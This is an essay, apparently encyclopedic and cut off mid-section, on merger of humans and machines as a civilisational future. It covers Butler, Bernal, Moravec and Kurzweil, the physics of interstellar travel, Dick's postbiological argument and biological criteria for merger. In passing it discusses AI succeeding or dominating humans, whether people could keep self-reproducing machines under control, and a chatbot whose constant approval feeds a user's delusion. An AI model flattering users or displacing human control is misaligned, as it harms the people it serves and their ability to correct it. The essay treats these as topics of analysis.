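# The merger of humans and machines as a long-term future for civilisation

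## What the merger idea claims and where it came from

The merger of humans and machines is a proposed long-term future in which the two form a lasting union, as one mind, one lineage or one society that neither could sustain alone. The idea comes up most often in writing about what would become of a civilisation that survived for thousands or millions of years and spread through space. Human bodies last about a century at best and need air, water and warmth. A machine can keep working for much longer if its parts are durable, or if something repairs and copies it. Many writers therefore expect an old, spacefaring civilisation to be postbiological, meaning that most of its intelligence would no longer run on living tissue.

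A civilisation could come to do nearly all its thinking in hardware in two ways. People might merge with their machines, for instance by wiring devices into their brains or moving their minds into computers, so that something of the human line carried on in whatever came next. Or machines might replace people without continuing any human mind, which is called succession. A visitor arriving a million years later might not be able to tell which had happened. Hybrids, meaning beings or groups with both human and machine working parts, might be the end point or only a stage on the way to something fully artificial.

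### Forecast, remedy and ideal

Advocates of merger tend to make three claims without clearly separating them. The first is that a merger will happen, or probably will. The second is that merging is people's best protection against being displaced by AI. The third is that a merged future would be good in itself, even if AI threatened no one.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The forecast depends on what engineers can build and what people will pay for or put up with, and someone can accept it while dreading the outcome. The remedy is sound only if merged people would fare better beside advanced AI than people who tried something else, such as keeping the AI under control or declining to build it. It could be sound even if nobody ever merged, just as a vaccine can work even if nobody takes it. The ideal is a judgement of value, so a century of falling computer prices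 is not evidence for or against it, and the appeal of a merged future is no reason to expect one.

Writers easily move from one of these claims to another. Sam Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), wrote both that the merge had already started and that it was probably our best-case scenario. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, comes close to making all three claims in two sentences of *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He describes transferring minds into computers as a real possibility, as highly desirable, and as a solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken" by machines. The British physicist J. D. Bernal had warned against mixing such claims in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). It opens with two futures, "the future of desire and the future of fate", which Bernal says human reason has never learnt to separate. He thought wishes most distort judgement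 about the near future, where people still feel tied to the men and events involved.

### The basic notions

A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals between a living brain and a computer. Some paralysed patients already use an implanted one to move a cursor on a screen by intending to move a hand. An interface can also send signals into the brain to produce a sensation.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An emulation of a chess grandmaster, for example, would have her memories, make her mistakes and get angry at the same things. A program that can only beat her at chess is not an emulation of her.

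Gradual replacement means exchanging a brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person goes on living. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that models a clump of about 100 neurons on a nearby computer, wires the model in, and gives the conscious patient a button for switching between the neurons and the model. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind runs on the computer.

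An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. These two standards can conflict. For example, a video feed that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning may do exactly what its owner intended and still be bad for the teenagers.

Lock-in is a state in which some value, rule or distribution of power will persist for a very long time and hardly anyone can change it. If the founders of a distant colony wrote a charter with no amendment process, and built machines to enforce it and copy it without error, the charter might outlast everyone who had agreed to it.

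Selection is the process by which the kinds that reproduce or grow faster come to make up most of a population. If an emulation could copy itself in an afternoon, while a human child took twenty years to grow up, emulations would outnumber people as soon as there was enough hardware to run them, even if nobody wished people any harm.

### From Butler to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that applied Darwin's theory to machinery. In the letter, now collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the steamship and noted that watches had shrunk from thirteenth-century clocks much as some animal lines had shrunk from larger ancestors. He argued that usefulness to people had done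 for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Humans, he wrote, were "creating our own successors" and would become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would depend on people for repair and reproduction, and he called the interests of the two races inseparable. Yet he ended the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. In an early description of lock-in, he added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun.

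Two years later the same newspaper printed a second piece by Butler, which took the opposite view. He now wrote that machines were extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as separate beings and await their triumph. In this account, the ape that first carried a stick had begun to add to its own body at will. Its descendants had become "vertebrate machinate" mammals, for whom a railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. Neither piece is wholly serious (the second opens with an apology for a late glass of whisky), but together they set out both succession and merger. They differ on whether a machine is a creature in its own right or part of the body that uses it, and later writers have continued to disagree about this.

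Bernal added surgery to the idea. He considered tools, clothes and spectacles already part of the effective human body, and thought the decisive step was to put a foreign object into living tissue. He told the rest as a fable, in which a person lives an ordinary life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years and then gives up the body. Surgeons house the brain in a short rigid cylinder, feed it through an artificial heart and lungs, and attach its nerves to various instruments and limbs. This postpones death for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. If a nerve can connect to an apparatus, it can also connect to another brain, and linked brains would in time work as a single compound mind. That mind could outlive its members, because the older ones would add their memories to a common stock before they died. In the last stage, synthetic parts replace the brain cells, and the new life "conserves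 none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, based on his reading of social forces rather than any calculation. He also saw that humanity might divide. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would transform themselves and leave for space, while the rest stayed on Earth in a well-run human zoo without knowing it was one. He thought the strongest obstacle to this was that scientists still identified with the rest of humanity. His writing reached a wide public through fiction. The novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged its influence in 1937, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, and other science fiction writers drew on it for decades.

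The word "cyborg" came out of the space race, and at first it meant something much more modest than a merger of humans and machines. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline (1960) argued that altering astronauts to suit space would be more logical than sealing them in a cabin. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. Their basic device was a control loop in which a sensor reads, say, blood pressure, and an implanted pump releases a drug in a dose set by the difference between the reading and a value suited to space. The pump already existed, and the article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin. Clynes and Kline called the whole self-regulating system of body and device a cyborg. It would work without conscious attention, leaving the astronaut free "to explore, to create, to think, and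 to feel".

So the first cyborg had a wholly human mind, and machinery took over only the upkeep of the body. Usage has since changed considerably. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, credited Clynes and Kline with the word in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a Nautilus extract from his last book, but used it for electronic beings that descend from AI systems and contain no flesh. A prediction that cyborgs will inherit the Earth may therefore refer to merger or succession, and the reader has to check which.

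Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway widened the claim from humanity to every civilisation in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), a book about extraterrestrial life. Its central warning, quoted by the historian of astronomy Steven Dick in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), was that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their complete control. MacGowan and Ordway thought a society could avoid this only by keeping its automata distinctly stupid compared with their makers, and by destroying them or wiping their memories at regular intervals. They were very confident that machines could think. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke, in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), quoted their assertion that a general-purpose computer can think in every sense of the word, provided that the definition of thinking is explicit. Clarke called this proviso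 the joker, because there are almost as many definitions of thinking as thinkers. The warning gives a society only the options of crippling its machines or obeying them, and does not mention merging with them.

Joining the machines was central to Moravec's thinking. In a passage of *Mind Children* (1988) that Dick quotes, he foresaw a postbiological future in which cultural change has "swept away" humanity and its own artificial offspring have taken its place. He saw merger as the way for individuals to avoid being left behind by this succession.

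He also tried to predict when the machines would arrive. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, started from the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second. A vision program needed at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal, so the retina was doing the equivalent of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain, which was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. Since the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, a supercomputer should match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in about forty. The compromise factor is a guess, but at that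 rate of progress, choosing 1,000 or 100,000 instead moves the dates by less than seven years. The greater weakness is that the calculation covers only raw computing power. It gives no method for writing the software, and it supports a future of machines without people just as well as one in which people live inside machines.

Moravec went further than Bernal. A living brain in a robot body, as Bernal had described, would still have what Moravec considered its biggest handicap, the brain's fixed and limited intelligence, so he thought the mind had to leave the brain as well. Once it ran as a program, it could think a thousand times faster, make backup copies of itself, travel by laser beam and exchange memories with other minds. In the long run, he wrote, a person would remember mostly other people's experiences, and memories of their own would have passed into other minds. This implies that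 the merger would preserve individuals only for a while before they dissolved into the civilisation.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience and gave it a date. In Dick's summary, his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes biological intelligence giving way to AI without hostility, as willing people have their brains scanned and go on living as software. In 2005 Kurzweil set the year 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, a change so deep that people cannot grasp it with their present intelligence. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date and focuses on extending the living brain. Kurzweil predicts that nanotechnology will connect the brain to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", and that people will thereby merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

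His main evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of information technology to become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that, after adjustment for inflation, one dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months, compared with every two years on Moravec's figure. The physicist Paul Davies objected to the 2005 book on the grounds that exponential growth never lasts, but the trend in the price of computing has held up well so far. However, the merger also requires a way to join living neurons to artificial ones, which cheaper chips do not provide by themselves.

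### Who holds the idea now

The idea today has supporters in the technology industry, including Kurzweil, who works for Google, and Altman, who runs OpenAI. It also has supporters in the study of the cosmos, where Dick and the astronomer Martin Rees expect machine intelligence to prevail beyond Earth, although Dick treats hybrids as a passing stage. Supporters differ on what should happen to humans. Lovelock, who died in 2022, welcomed electronic successors and hoped only for a peaceful retirement for humanity, while Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Among those who reject the idea, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections may lose their force over the longer term, but this addresses whether the merger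 will happen, not whether it should. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Émile Torres (2026) accepts that the process is under way but opposes it. Torres expects uploaded minds to be a new species, and doubts that the billionaires who own the computers would let everyone else upload their minds.

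## Why space travel is thought to favour long-lived machines

People who expect machine intelligence to prevail beyond Earth reason mostly from physics. The stars are so far apart that a ship will take decades or centuries to travel between them, which is a long time to keep a crew alive but may not be a long wait for a machine. They conclude that only machines will spread from star to star and, much less convincingly, that people who want a place in that future will have to become machines themselves.

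### Distance, speed and energy

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light-years away. Not counting the time needed to speed up and slow down, a ship would take about 42 years to reach it at a tenth of the speed of light, and 425 years at a hundredth. No spacecraft has come near either speed. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in September 1977, travels at about 61,155 kilometres an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. It took until 18 November 2026 to get one light-day from Earth, and at that speed it would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima.

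Martin Rees writes in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015) that journeys beyond the nearby stars would take longer than a human lifetime. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it at a tenth of light speed would take a million years. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, Rees writes that a trip to another star would outlast a human life even with nuclear, antimatter or giant-laser propulsion, which is too strong a claim for the nearest star. A ship averaging a little over 5 per cent of light speed would get there within eighty years, and someone who left at 25 on a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would arrive at 67.

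Going faster shortens the trip, but the energy needed rises with the square of the speed. Each kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed carries about 450 trillion joules, roughly what 100,000 tonnes of TNT release, and the ship has to lose all of that energy to stop, so the weight of the crew's supplies matters a great deal. On the International Space Station, each astronaut needs over a tonne of food, water and other supplies from Earth every year, as the Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth notes in *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human*. At that rate, one traveller's supplies for 42 years would weigh more than 42 tonnes. Bringing them up to a tenth of light speed would take about 3 per cent of humanity's annual energy use, even with a perfect engine. Better recycling would reduce the weight, but recycling equipment also has mass and can break down.

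In H+ Magazine's *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel* (2011), Keith Wiley, a writer on mind uploading, listed what a human crew needs besides food and water: a large living space, heating and cooling, pressurised air, shielding, gravity or a substitute, and limits on acceleration. A robot can also run directly on a reactor's electricity, whereas a crew must first turn that energy into food, losing some of it in the process.

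Cold is another burden for a body, but it helps a computer. A computer at temperature T can process at most E/(kT ln 2) bits with an amount of energy E, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, use this limit to argue that advanced civilisations would drift towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, the limit is about a hundred times higher than at room temperature. They add that starlight would keep any real machine somewhat warmer than that.

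Machines do not use less energy than humans in every respect. Rees estimates that the computer that beat a Go champion in 2016 used several hundred kilowatts during the game, while the champion's brain used about 30 watts. The computer's figure is specific to the hardware of 2016, while the human brain still uses about the same power. Nearly all the energy a human traveller needs goes to supporting the body and the sealed habitat around it, with little needed for thinking.

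Radiation threatens both people and machines. Wordsworth and Cockell (2024), in *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments*, call it a major hazard to humans at some times and places in the solar system. Dick follows MacGowan and Ordway in expecting artificial beings to tolerate it better, along with vacuum, extreme temperatures and hard acceleration. Fast particles also flip bits in a computer's memory and slowly damage its circuits, but machines still have the advantage because engineers can shield a small box far more cheaply than a settlement, and can store several copies of its memory and compare them.

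### How long machines last

All this matters little if the machine breaks down on the way. If a part fails at a constant rate and has a mean life of m years, the chance that it still works after t years is e^(−t/m). A part with a mean life of 50 years has about a 43 per cent chance of lasting through the 42-year trip and about a 1 in 5,000 chance (e^(−8.5)) of lasting 425 years. A ship also depends on many parts. If it needs all of ten such parts to keep working, its chance of completing even the 42-year trip is again about 1 in 5,000, because the ten chances multiply. These estimates are optimistic, since most real parts wear out and fail more often as they age.

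Relying on sturdier parts is not very practical, because a single part would need a mean life of about 42,000 years to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 425 years. Running many copies at once from the start hardly helps either, since the ship would need some 3,400 of them for an even chance that one still worked at the end. Spares that stay switched off work much better. The part will fail 8.5 times on average during the trip, and sixteen spares give a better than 99 per cent chance of having enough, provided that they do not decay in storage and that something on board can fit them.

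Regular repair can do as well with only a few copies running. Suppose three copies of the part run together, and once a year a robot replaces any that have failed. The ship loses the function only if all three fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 8 in a million. Over 425 years, the robot would use about 25 new parts, and the total risk of losing the function would be about a third of one per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, and a design fault common to all three copies would make the risk higher. If the ship is preserving information, such as a program or an emulated mind, replacing a copy only requires rewriting some memory, which is how Moravec's backup copies would work.

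The claim that machines last therefore depends on something continuing to repair or copy them. No living cell is close to a billion years old, but life on Earth has lasted 3.8 billion years because cells make new cells. Wordsworth points out that no machine in space has yet taken raw materials from its surroundings and used them for repair and growth, as bacteria do all the time. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build copies of itself, but the most advanced self-assembling robots still start from components that people have made elsewhere. Chips would be particularly hard to make away from Earth because their manufacture begins with quartz sand, which is common on Earth thanks to billions of years of plate tectonics and water but very rare in the rest of the solar system.

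A reader commenting on Paul Gilster's essay *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) thought Wordsworth was asking too much, because machines could make most of their own structure with fabricators and a library of blueprints, and bring only the high-technology components with them. That might work for building a base on an asteroid, but on a voyage of centuries the machines could not replace the components they had brought.

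The Voyager probes are the nearest thing to a real test of how long a machine can last in space. NASA planned a five-year mission, according to UNN's *Humanity's most distant spacecraft, "Voyager 1," has stopped transmitting scientific data*, and Voyager 1 has now run for 49 years. That is longer than the trip to Proxima would take at a tenth of light speed, but less than an eighth of the time it would take at a hundredth. The probe is also wearing out. Its electricity comes from the heat of decaying plutonium and drops by about 4 watts a year, as Discover's *As Voyager 1 Nears a Historic Milestone, NASA Uses Clever Engineering* explains. Engineers have therefore been switching instruments off, and two of the original ten remain. This plutonium has a half-life of about 88 years, so less than 4 per cent would be left after the 425 years of the slower trip. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*,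 also reports that a diaphragm is breaking up inside a fuel tank. If the debris disables the thrusters, the probe can no longer point its antenna at Earth.

In mid-November 2026, just before the light-day milestone, the mission team found that Voyager 1's radio signal contained no data. NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November. Engineers took until June 2024 to fix a similar fault that occurred in November 2023, as Tangermann (2026) recalls in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. Voyager 1 has lasted partly because people keep repairing it remotely. A command now takes 24 hours to reach the probe, and the reply takes another 24. At Proxima, a single exchange would take eight and a half years, so a starship would have to carry a person or machine that could repair it. So far, humans have been the best at making repairs in space. Seven astronauts flew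 up to correct the Hubble telescope's blurred images, and four more crews serviced it afterwards.

### Dick's argument from age

Dick has another argument, based on time, which unlike those about distance and decay would apply even to a civilisation that never left home. It starts with the greatest age a civilisation could have reached by now, which he calls A. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and Dick assumes that the first Sun-like stars formed within about its first billion years, with rocky planets following soon after. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in the Milky Way four or five billion years ago. Other astronomers used different methods, and Dick concludes from all the estimates that A is between 1.7 and 8 billion years.

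The lifetime of a technological civilisation, L, is far harder to estimate. Humanity is the only example, and it shows only that L can be at least 100 years, counting from the start of radio. Dick thinks L could be much longer. States have risen and fallen for five thousand years while civilisation as a whole has continued, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would end it everywhere. A comet or asteroid big enough to bring civilisation down might strike about every 300,000 years. A people that had learnt to prevent such disasters, or had settled partly in space, might survive for billions of years, in which case L would approach A.

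Over such periods, Dick argues, cultural change overtakes biological evolution because it is so much faster. Under what he calls the Intelligence Principle, the central force in cultural evolution is the drive to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". The capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, and genetic engineering can only work within the brain's structure, so Dick expects most of the improvement to come through AI. He adds that a society that passed up this opportunity would put itself in danger.

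He derives a table of stages from these premises, counting time from when a civilisation enters the age of electronic computers. On Earth, that was about eighty years ago.

| Lifetime of the civilisation (L) | Stage | What it means for a radio search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but near the human level, so a search could succeed |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of machine and biology (cyborg) | Searchers would need hybrid techniques |
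| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Advanced AI, and direct radio contact is unlikely |

Merger belongs to the middle row. Dick describes that stage as a transition zone, which cyborgs and genetically engineered humans may occupy for up to 900 years. That is less than a millionth of the lifetime of a civilisation that lasts a billion years. He still speaks of an "interstellar humanity" after that stage, but he stretches "humanity" to include humans' artificial descendants.

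The same arithmetic produces Dick's most striking claim, that only one civilisation in a million is biological. It assumes a biological phase of about a thousand years and a total life of about a billion. If civilisations typically died out after 10,000 years instead, about a tenth of those alive at any moment would still be in their first thousand. The boundaries in the table are just as uncertain, because Dick takes them from what Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler expected to happen on Earth and applies them to the whole universe.

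Dick acknowledges that social scientists have no accepted theory of how culture evolves, and that even a good theory would not let anyone predict the future of human culture, let alone an alien one. Without a theory, he argues, one can only extend present trends using the most general ideas about evolution. The Intelligence Principle therefore remains an assumption. Societies sometimes refuse technologies that might make their members more intelligent. Many countries, for example, forbid doctors to edit the genes of embryos that will become children. The principle can hold despite such refusals only if some societies adopt the technologies anyway and then outgrow the rest, which is an argument from selection and needs its own evidence.

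### Settlers who change themselves

Rees gives a more detailed account, in which settlers on Mars have both a reason to merge with machines and the freedom to do it. He expects the settlers to be privately funded adventurers, because robots can do the science more cheaply and Western governments will not expose civilians to the danger. By 2100 a few may have bases that do not depend on Earth. Conditions will be harsher than in the Antarctic or at the top of Everest, so the settlers will need to adapt, and regulators will be too far away to stop them. In Nautilus' *Humans Living on Mars May Not Be Human for Long* (2023), which reports a podcast interview, Rees predicts that genetic changes and cyborg technology will make them a different species within a few hundred years. They might then become fully electronic, with no need for an atmosphere and no bones to weaken in low gravity. Rees thinks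 they would be nearly immortal and would set off for other stars.

Animal experiments suggest how strong the pressure to adapt could be. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that 0.67 of Earth's gravity was the lowest level found to preserve certain measures of muscle in mice. Gravity on Mars is about 0.38 of Earth's. The paper does not treat the mouse result as a threshold for humans, and calls for studies that cover whole life cycles, because a lasting settlement needs healthy children as well as fit adults.

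The early part of Rees's story is easier to believe than the end. Someone with weakening bones has an obvious use for a drug, an implant or an edited gene, much as Clynes and Kline imagined for their astronauts, but none of these leads naturally to an electronic mind. A few hundred adventurers would also lack the laboratories and chip factories to invent one, so they would have to import the technology from Earth, where people could use it first. Rees himself allows that the first travellers to the stars might be organic beings who had overcome death or learnt to hibernate. He also warns against expecting mass emigration, so most people in his future stay on Earth and have no need to adapt to Mars.

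### Taking the biosphere along

Wordsworth hopes the whole biosphere will spread into space, which he finds more inspiring than a future of robots alone or of people surrounded by mechanical life support. This would start with enclosed ecosystems on the Moon, on Mars or inside water-rich asteroids, and life would adapt to more places over time.

He and Cockell have calculated whether the physics allows this. They considered shelters that living things could build for themselves, with walls that let in visible light but keep in heat and gas. In a sphere one metre in radius with walls five centimetres thick, an internal pressure of 10 kilopascals puts a stress of about 0.1 megapascals on the wall, and some translucent bioplastics can bear 10 to 40 megapascals. A few centimetres of insulation as good as silica aerogel, a very light solid foam, could keep the inside at 15°C from Earth's distance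 from the Sun to about five times that distance. A habitat ten metres in radius, with a centimetre of good sealing material, would take about 13,000 years to lose most of its gas.

These calculations apply to algae and other photosynthetic life. A pressure of 10 kilopascals is a third of that on the summit of Everest, far too low for people. The shelters also depend on sunlight, which is about 18 billion times weaker halfway to Proxima than at Earth, so a ship there would need a reactor and lamps. Living habitats could perhaps fill much of the solar system, but they do not solve the problem of travelling between stars.

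Sealed ecosystems have not had much success so far. In Biosphere 2, an experiment in Arizona in the early 1990s, eight people lived sealed in a building of just over three acres with its own rainforest, wetlands and coral reef. Carbon dioxide levels were unstable and the group quarrelled. Each person had about 0.15 hectares, whereas someone in an industrial country typically draws on 3 to 10. *Applied Astrobiology* (2025) nonetheless holds that lasting settlements in space will need biological systems, because they recycle waste so well.

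A voyage of thousands of years would be harder still. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) considers world ships, vessels that would keep an ecosystem alive all the way to another star, and identifies several problems with them. Nobody knows which species such a ship could safely leave behind. Elephants need a forest, for instance, but some of the forest's plants may need elephant dung, and the insects that pollinate other plants may feed on the dung. Human culture would also change over the generations, and the crew might eventually be unable to read the ship's operating manuals.

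A settlement near Earth could deal with such difficulties one at a time because it could keep importing whatever it failed to grow, but a starship could not import supplies. Inside the solar system, then, the main advantage of machines is that they are cheaper, while between the stars a living crew might fail altogether. Hibernation would narrow the difference, because a sleeping crew would need little room and would not quarrel. Wiley accepts that hibernation will probably arrive before human-level AI or uploading, but expects all three to arrive before anyone can build a starship. By then, he argues, a crew of computerised minds will be the easier choice, as it could travel without bodies and manufacture them at the destination. His argument depends on a guess about the order in which these technologies will arrive, and uploading is the least certain of them.

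### The silent sky

If long-lived machines are well suited to space, some built by other civilisations ought to be here already. A machine travelling at a hundredth of light speed could cross the Milky Way in ten million years, and on Dick's estimates other civilisations could have had billions of years to send one. Astronomers have found no trace of any. This puzzle is the Fermi paradox, and Tipler concluded from it that there are no other civilisations.

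Dick replies that artificial minds need not think like biological ones. They would probably have little interest in talking to beings as primitive as humans, and might prefer listening to sending. Rees adds that an efficiently compressed signal looks much like noise to anyone who cannot decode it. Both suggestions are possible, but they make the theory hard to test, since a galaxy full of silent machines would look just like an empty one. The paradox is a weaker objection to forecasts about humanity, because if nobody else exists, the quiet sky is no evidence about what people's descendants will become.

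The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks advanced civilisations may stay at home. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading and using up new resources, with a "city-state", which stays compact and works on efficiency. He agrees that advanced civilisations will be postbiological, and that is why he doubts they will expand. The urge to leave many offspring and fill every empty place is a product of natural selection, so beings who no longer reproduce in that way have no obvious reason to keep it. Expansion also takes a lot of resources, and messages between distant parts are slow. There is plenty of energy at home. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a burnt-out star could yield at least ten times as much. A civilisation that wasted so little would be very hard to see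 from a distance.

Critics can reply that if even one society in a thousand chose to spread, it would in time hold most of the territory. Ćirković's best answer is that such a society should be visible by now, and nobody has seen one. If he is right, a civilisation could turn into machinery without spreading into space, for reasons unrelated to the demands of space travel.

### From machines in space to merged people

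Even if all the physical premises are correct, they show only that machines should do the travelling. People could stay as they are and send the machines.

People can send machines into space without merging with them, and they already do. Robots have orbited or flown past every planet, while no person has gone farther than the neighbourhood of the Moon. In Tipler's imagined colonisation of the galaxy, self-reproducing machines as intelligent as humans settle it while a flesh-and-blood species remains in charge of them. This plan breaks no physical law, but whether people could stay in charge is a question about alignment, and the distances involved would make it harder. Rees is enthusiastic about Mars but says that, as a scientist or practical man, he sees little purpose in sending people into space at all. He suggests that if the galaxy turns out to be lifeless, its settlement might be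 better left to robotic fabricators.

Dick's argument has the same gap. The Intelligence Principle predicts that a society will increase its intelligence by whatever means it can, but not whose intelligence will increase. A society could satisfy the principle by continually improving its AI without changing its members' brains.

Wiley suggests a motive for sending uploaded minds rather than ordinary robots. He argues that astronauts followed the early probes to the Moon because the probes were only tools and people wanted to feel the dust under their own feet. In his view, an uploaded mind would have a robot's practical advantages without being a mere tool, since to launch one "is to send ourselves". Gilster says the public finds it hard to identify with a machine's adventures, and he expects the builders of starships to make their passengers as close to human as they can.

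Space travel gives some people a good reason to want uploading, if an upload is the same person, which many philosophers doubt. But that is no reason to expect a whole civilisation to upload. A few thousand explorers could leave as software while billions of people stayed behind in their bodies, as most Europeans stayed in Europe when others sailed for America.

People who merge with machines but remain partly biological would also gain few of the physical advantages that machines have in space. Bernal's brain in a cylinder would weigh much less than a whole person, but it would still need oxygen, nourishment, warmth and shielding. An astronaut with a computer in her head would need as much food as one without. Only a traveller with no living parts could shut down for four centuries, run directly on electricity and start again from a copy after an accident. If the argument from space supports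 any kind of merger, it supports complete emulation much more than a lasting hybrid.

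## What counts as a merger

Writers use "merger" for things that have little in common, including a lasting hybrid of human and machine, a complete emulation of a human mind, a driver who can't navigate without a phone, and a future in which a million minds have combined into one. Whether a merger is likely, or has already begun, depends on which of these they mean.

### The kinds of merger

In the weakest sense, people merge with machines by using them all the time. When Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already started, he was thinking partly of phones and social media feeds. Few would deny that this has happened, but it has no bearing on mind uploading or interstellar travel.

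Mutual dependence is a stronger condition, because each side has to need the other. *Position* (2026) uses the term "symbiotic cognition" for a person and an AI that form one thinking unit and constrain each other, as a radiologist and a diagnostic program might if each regularly caught the other's mistakes. A notebook does not qualify, since it only extends its owner's memory. *Cognition spaces* (2026) sorts human–AI pairs by how tightly they are coupled. A robot vacuum cleaner is only an instrument. A language model that works as a collaborator has a repertoire of its own, and the partnership lasts only while the two sides' goals overlap. In the tightest pairs, the person and the machine perceive and decide together. If the person in such a pair can no longer correct the machine, for instance because a chatbot's constant approval has fed a delusion, the paper calls the pair a "humanbot".

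Having a machine implanted in the body may not be enough to count as merging with it. *The ethics of explantation* classes an implant as a body part if it does a body part's work to a significant degree. An artificial hip meets that standard, but few people would say its owner had merged with a machine.

Gradual replacement and emulation both end with a mind that runs wholly on hardware. Gradual replacement produces a hybrid during the transition, but emulation may never produce one. Both count as mergers because, if the result is the same person, a particular human mind continues in the machine.

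Fusing several minds, as in Bernal's linked brains or Moravec's exchanged memories, raises the question of how many people remain, and the machines may only connect the minds. In a mixed society, humans and AI stay separate beings and share only a way of life. *Cognition spaces* describes a small society of this kind, which Halloy and colleagues built by putting robots among living insects. The robots gave off the right chemical cues and moved in the right way, so the insects accepted them. The mixed group reached collective decisions just as an all-insect group does, and the robots could sway those decisions even when they were in the minority.

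Succession is not a merger, because no human mind continues. It need not involve violence, and the successors might preserve human languages and music. Forecasts often fail to distinguish succession from merger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron*, predicts that people will either merge with a non-organic system or have intelligent software replace their brains. The replacement is emulation if the software continues the mind that was in the brain, and succession if it is only more intelligent. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns of a "major transition" in which AI would replace or at least dominate humans. Biologists more often use that term for the joining of separate organisms into one, so the term alone does not show which outcome a writer expects.

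### One cell from two microbes

The most exact criterion comes from evolutionary biology, because biologists have long had to decide when a group of organisms has become a single organism. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, reproduce, and pass on traits that affect how well their offspring reproduce. A transition in individuality has occurred when things that once reproduced separately have become parts of larger things that themselves vary, reproduce, and pass on such traits.

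The standard example is the complex cell, which makes up every animal and plant. It arose when one microbe, a bacterium, came to live inside another, an archaeon. The association was probably loose at first, and may have been hostile. Over time the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes and became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, while the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. When the cell divides, each daughter gets a nucleus and some mitochondria, so a pair that works well together leaves more pairs like itself, and selection acts on the pair. Dogs and their owners can also depend on each other, but they reproduce separately, so selection cannot act on a dog and its owner as a unit.

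Joint reproduction seems to require selection on pairs, but that selection cannot begin until pairs reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the environment can provide that initial reproduction. He imagines bacteria that form mats around reeds in a pond, with the reeds too far apart for the mats to join. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new one. The mats vary, die and leave offspring that resemble them, although no cell has any inborn ability to be part of a body. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

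He also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 wells with equal numbers of two bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, some communities were still yellow. In a control, where they chose the surviving communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely.

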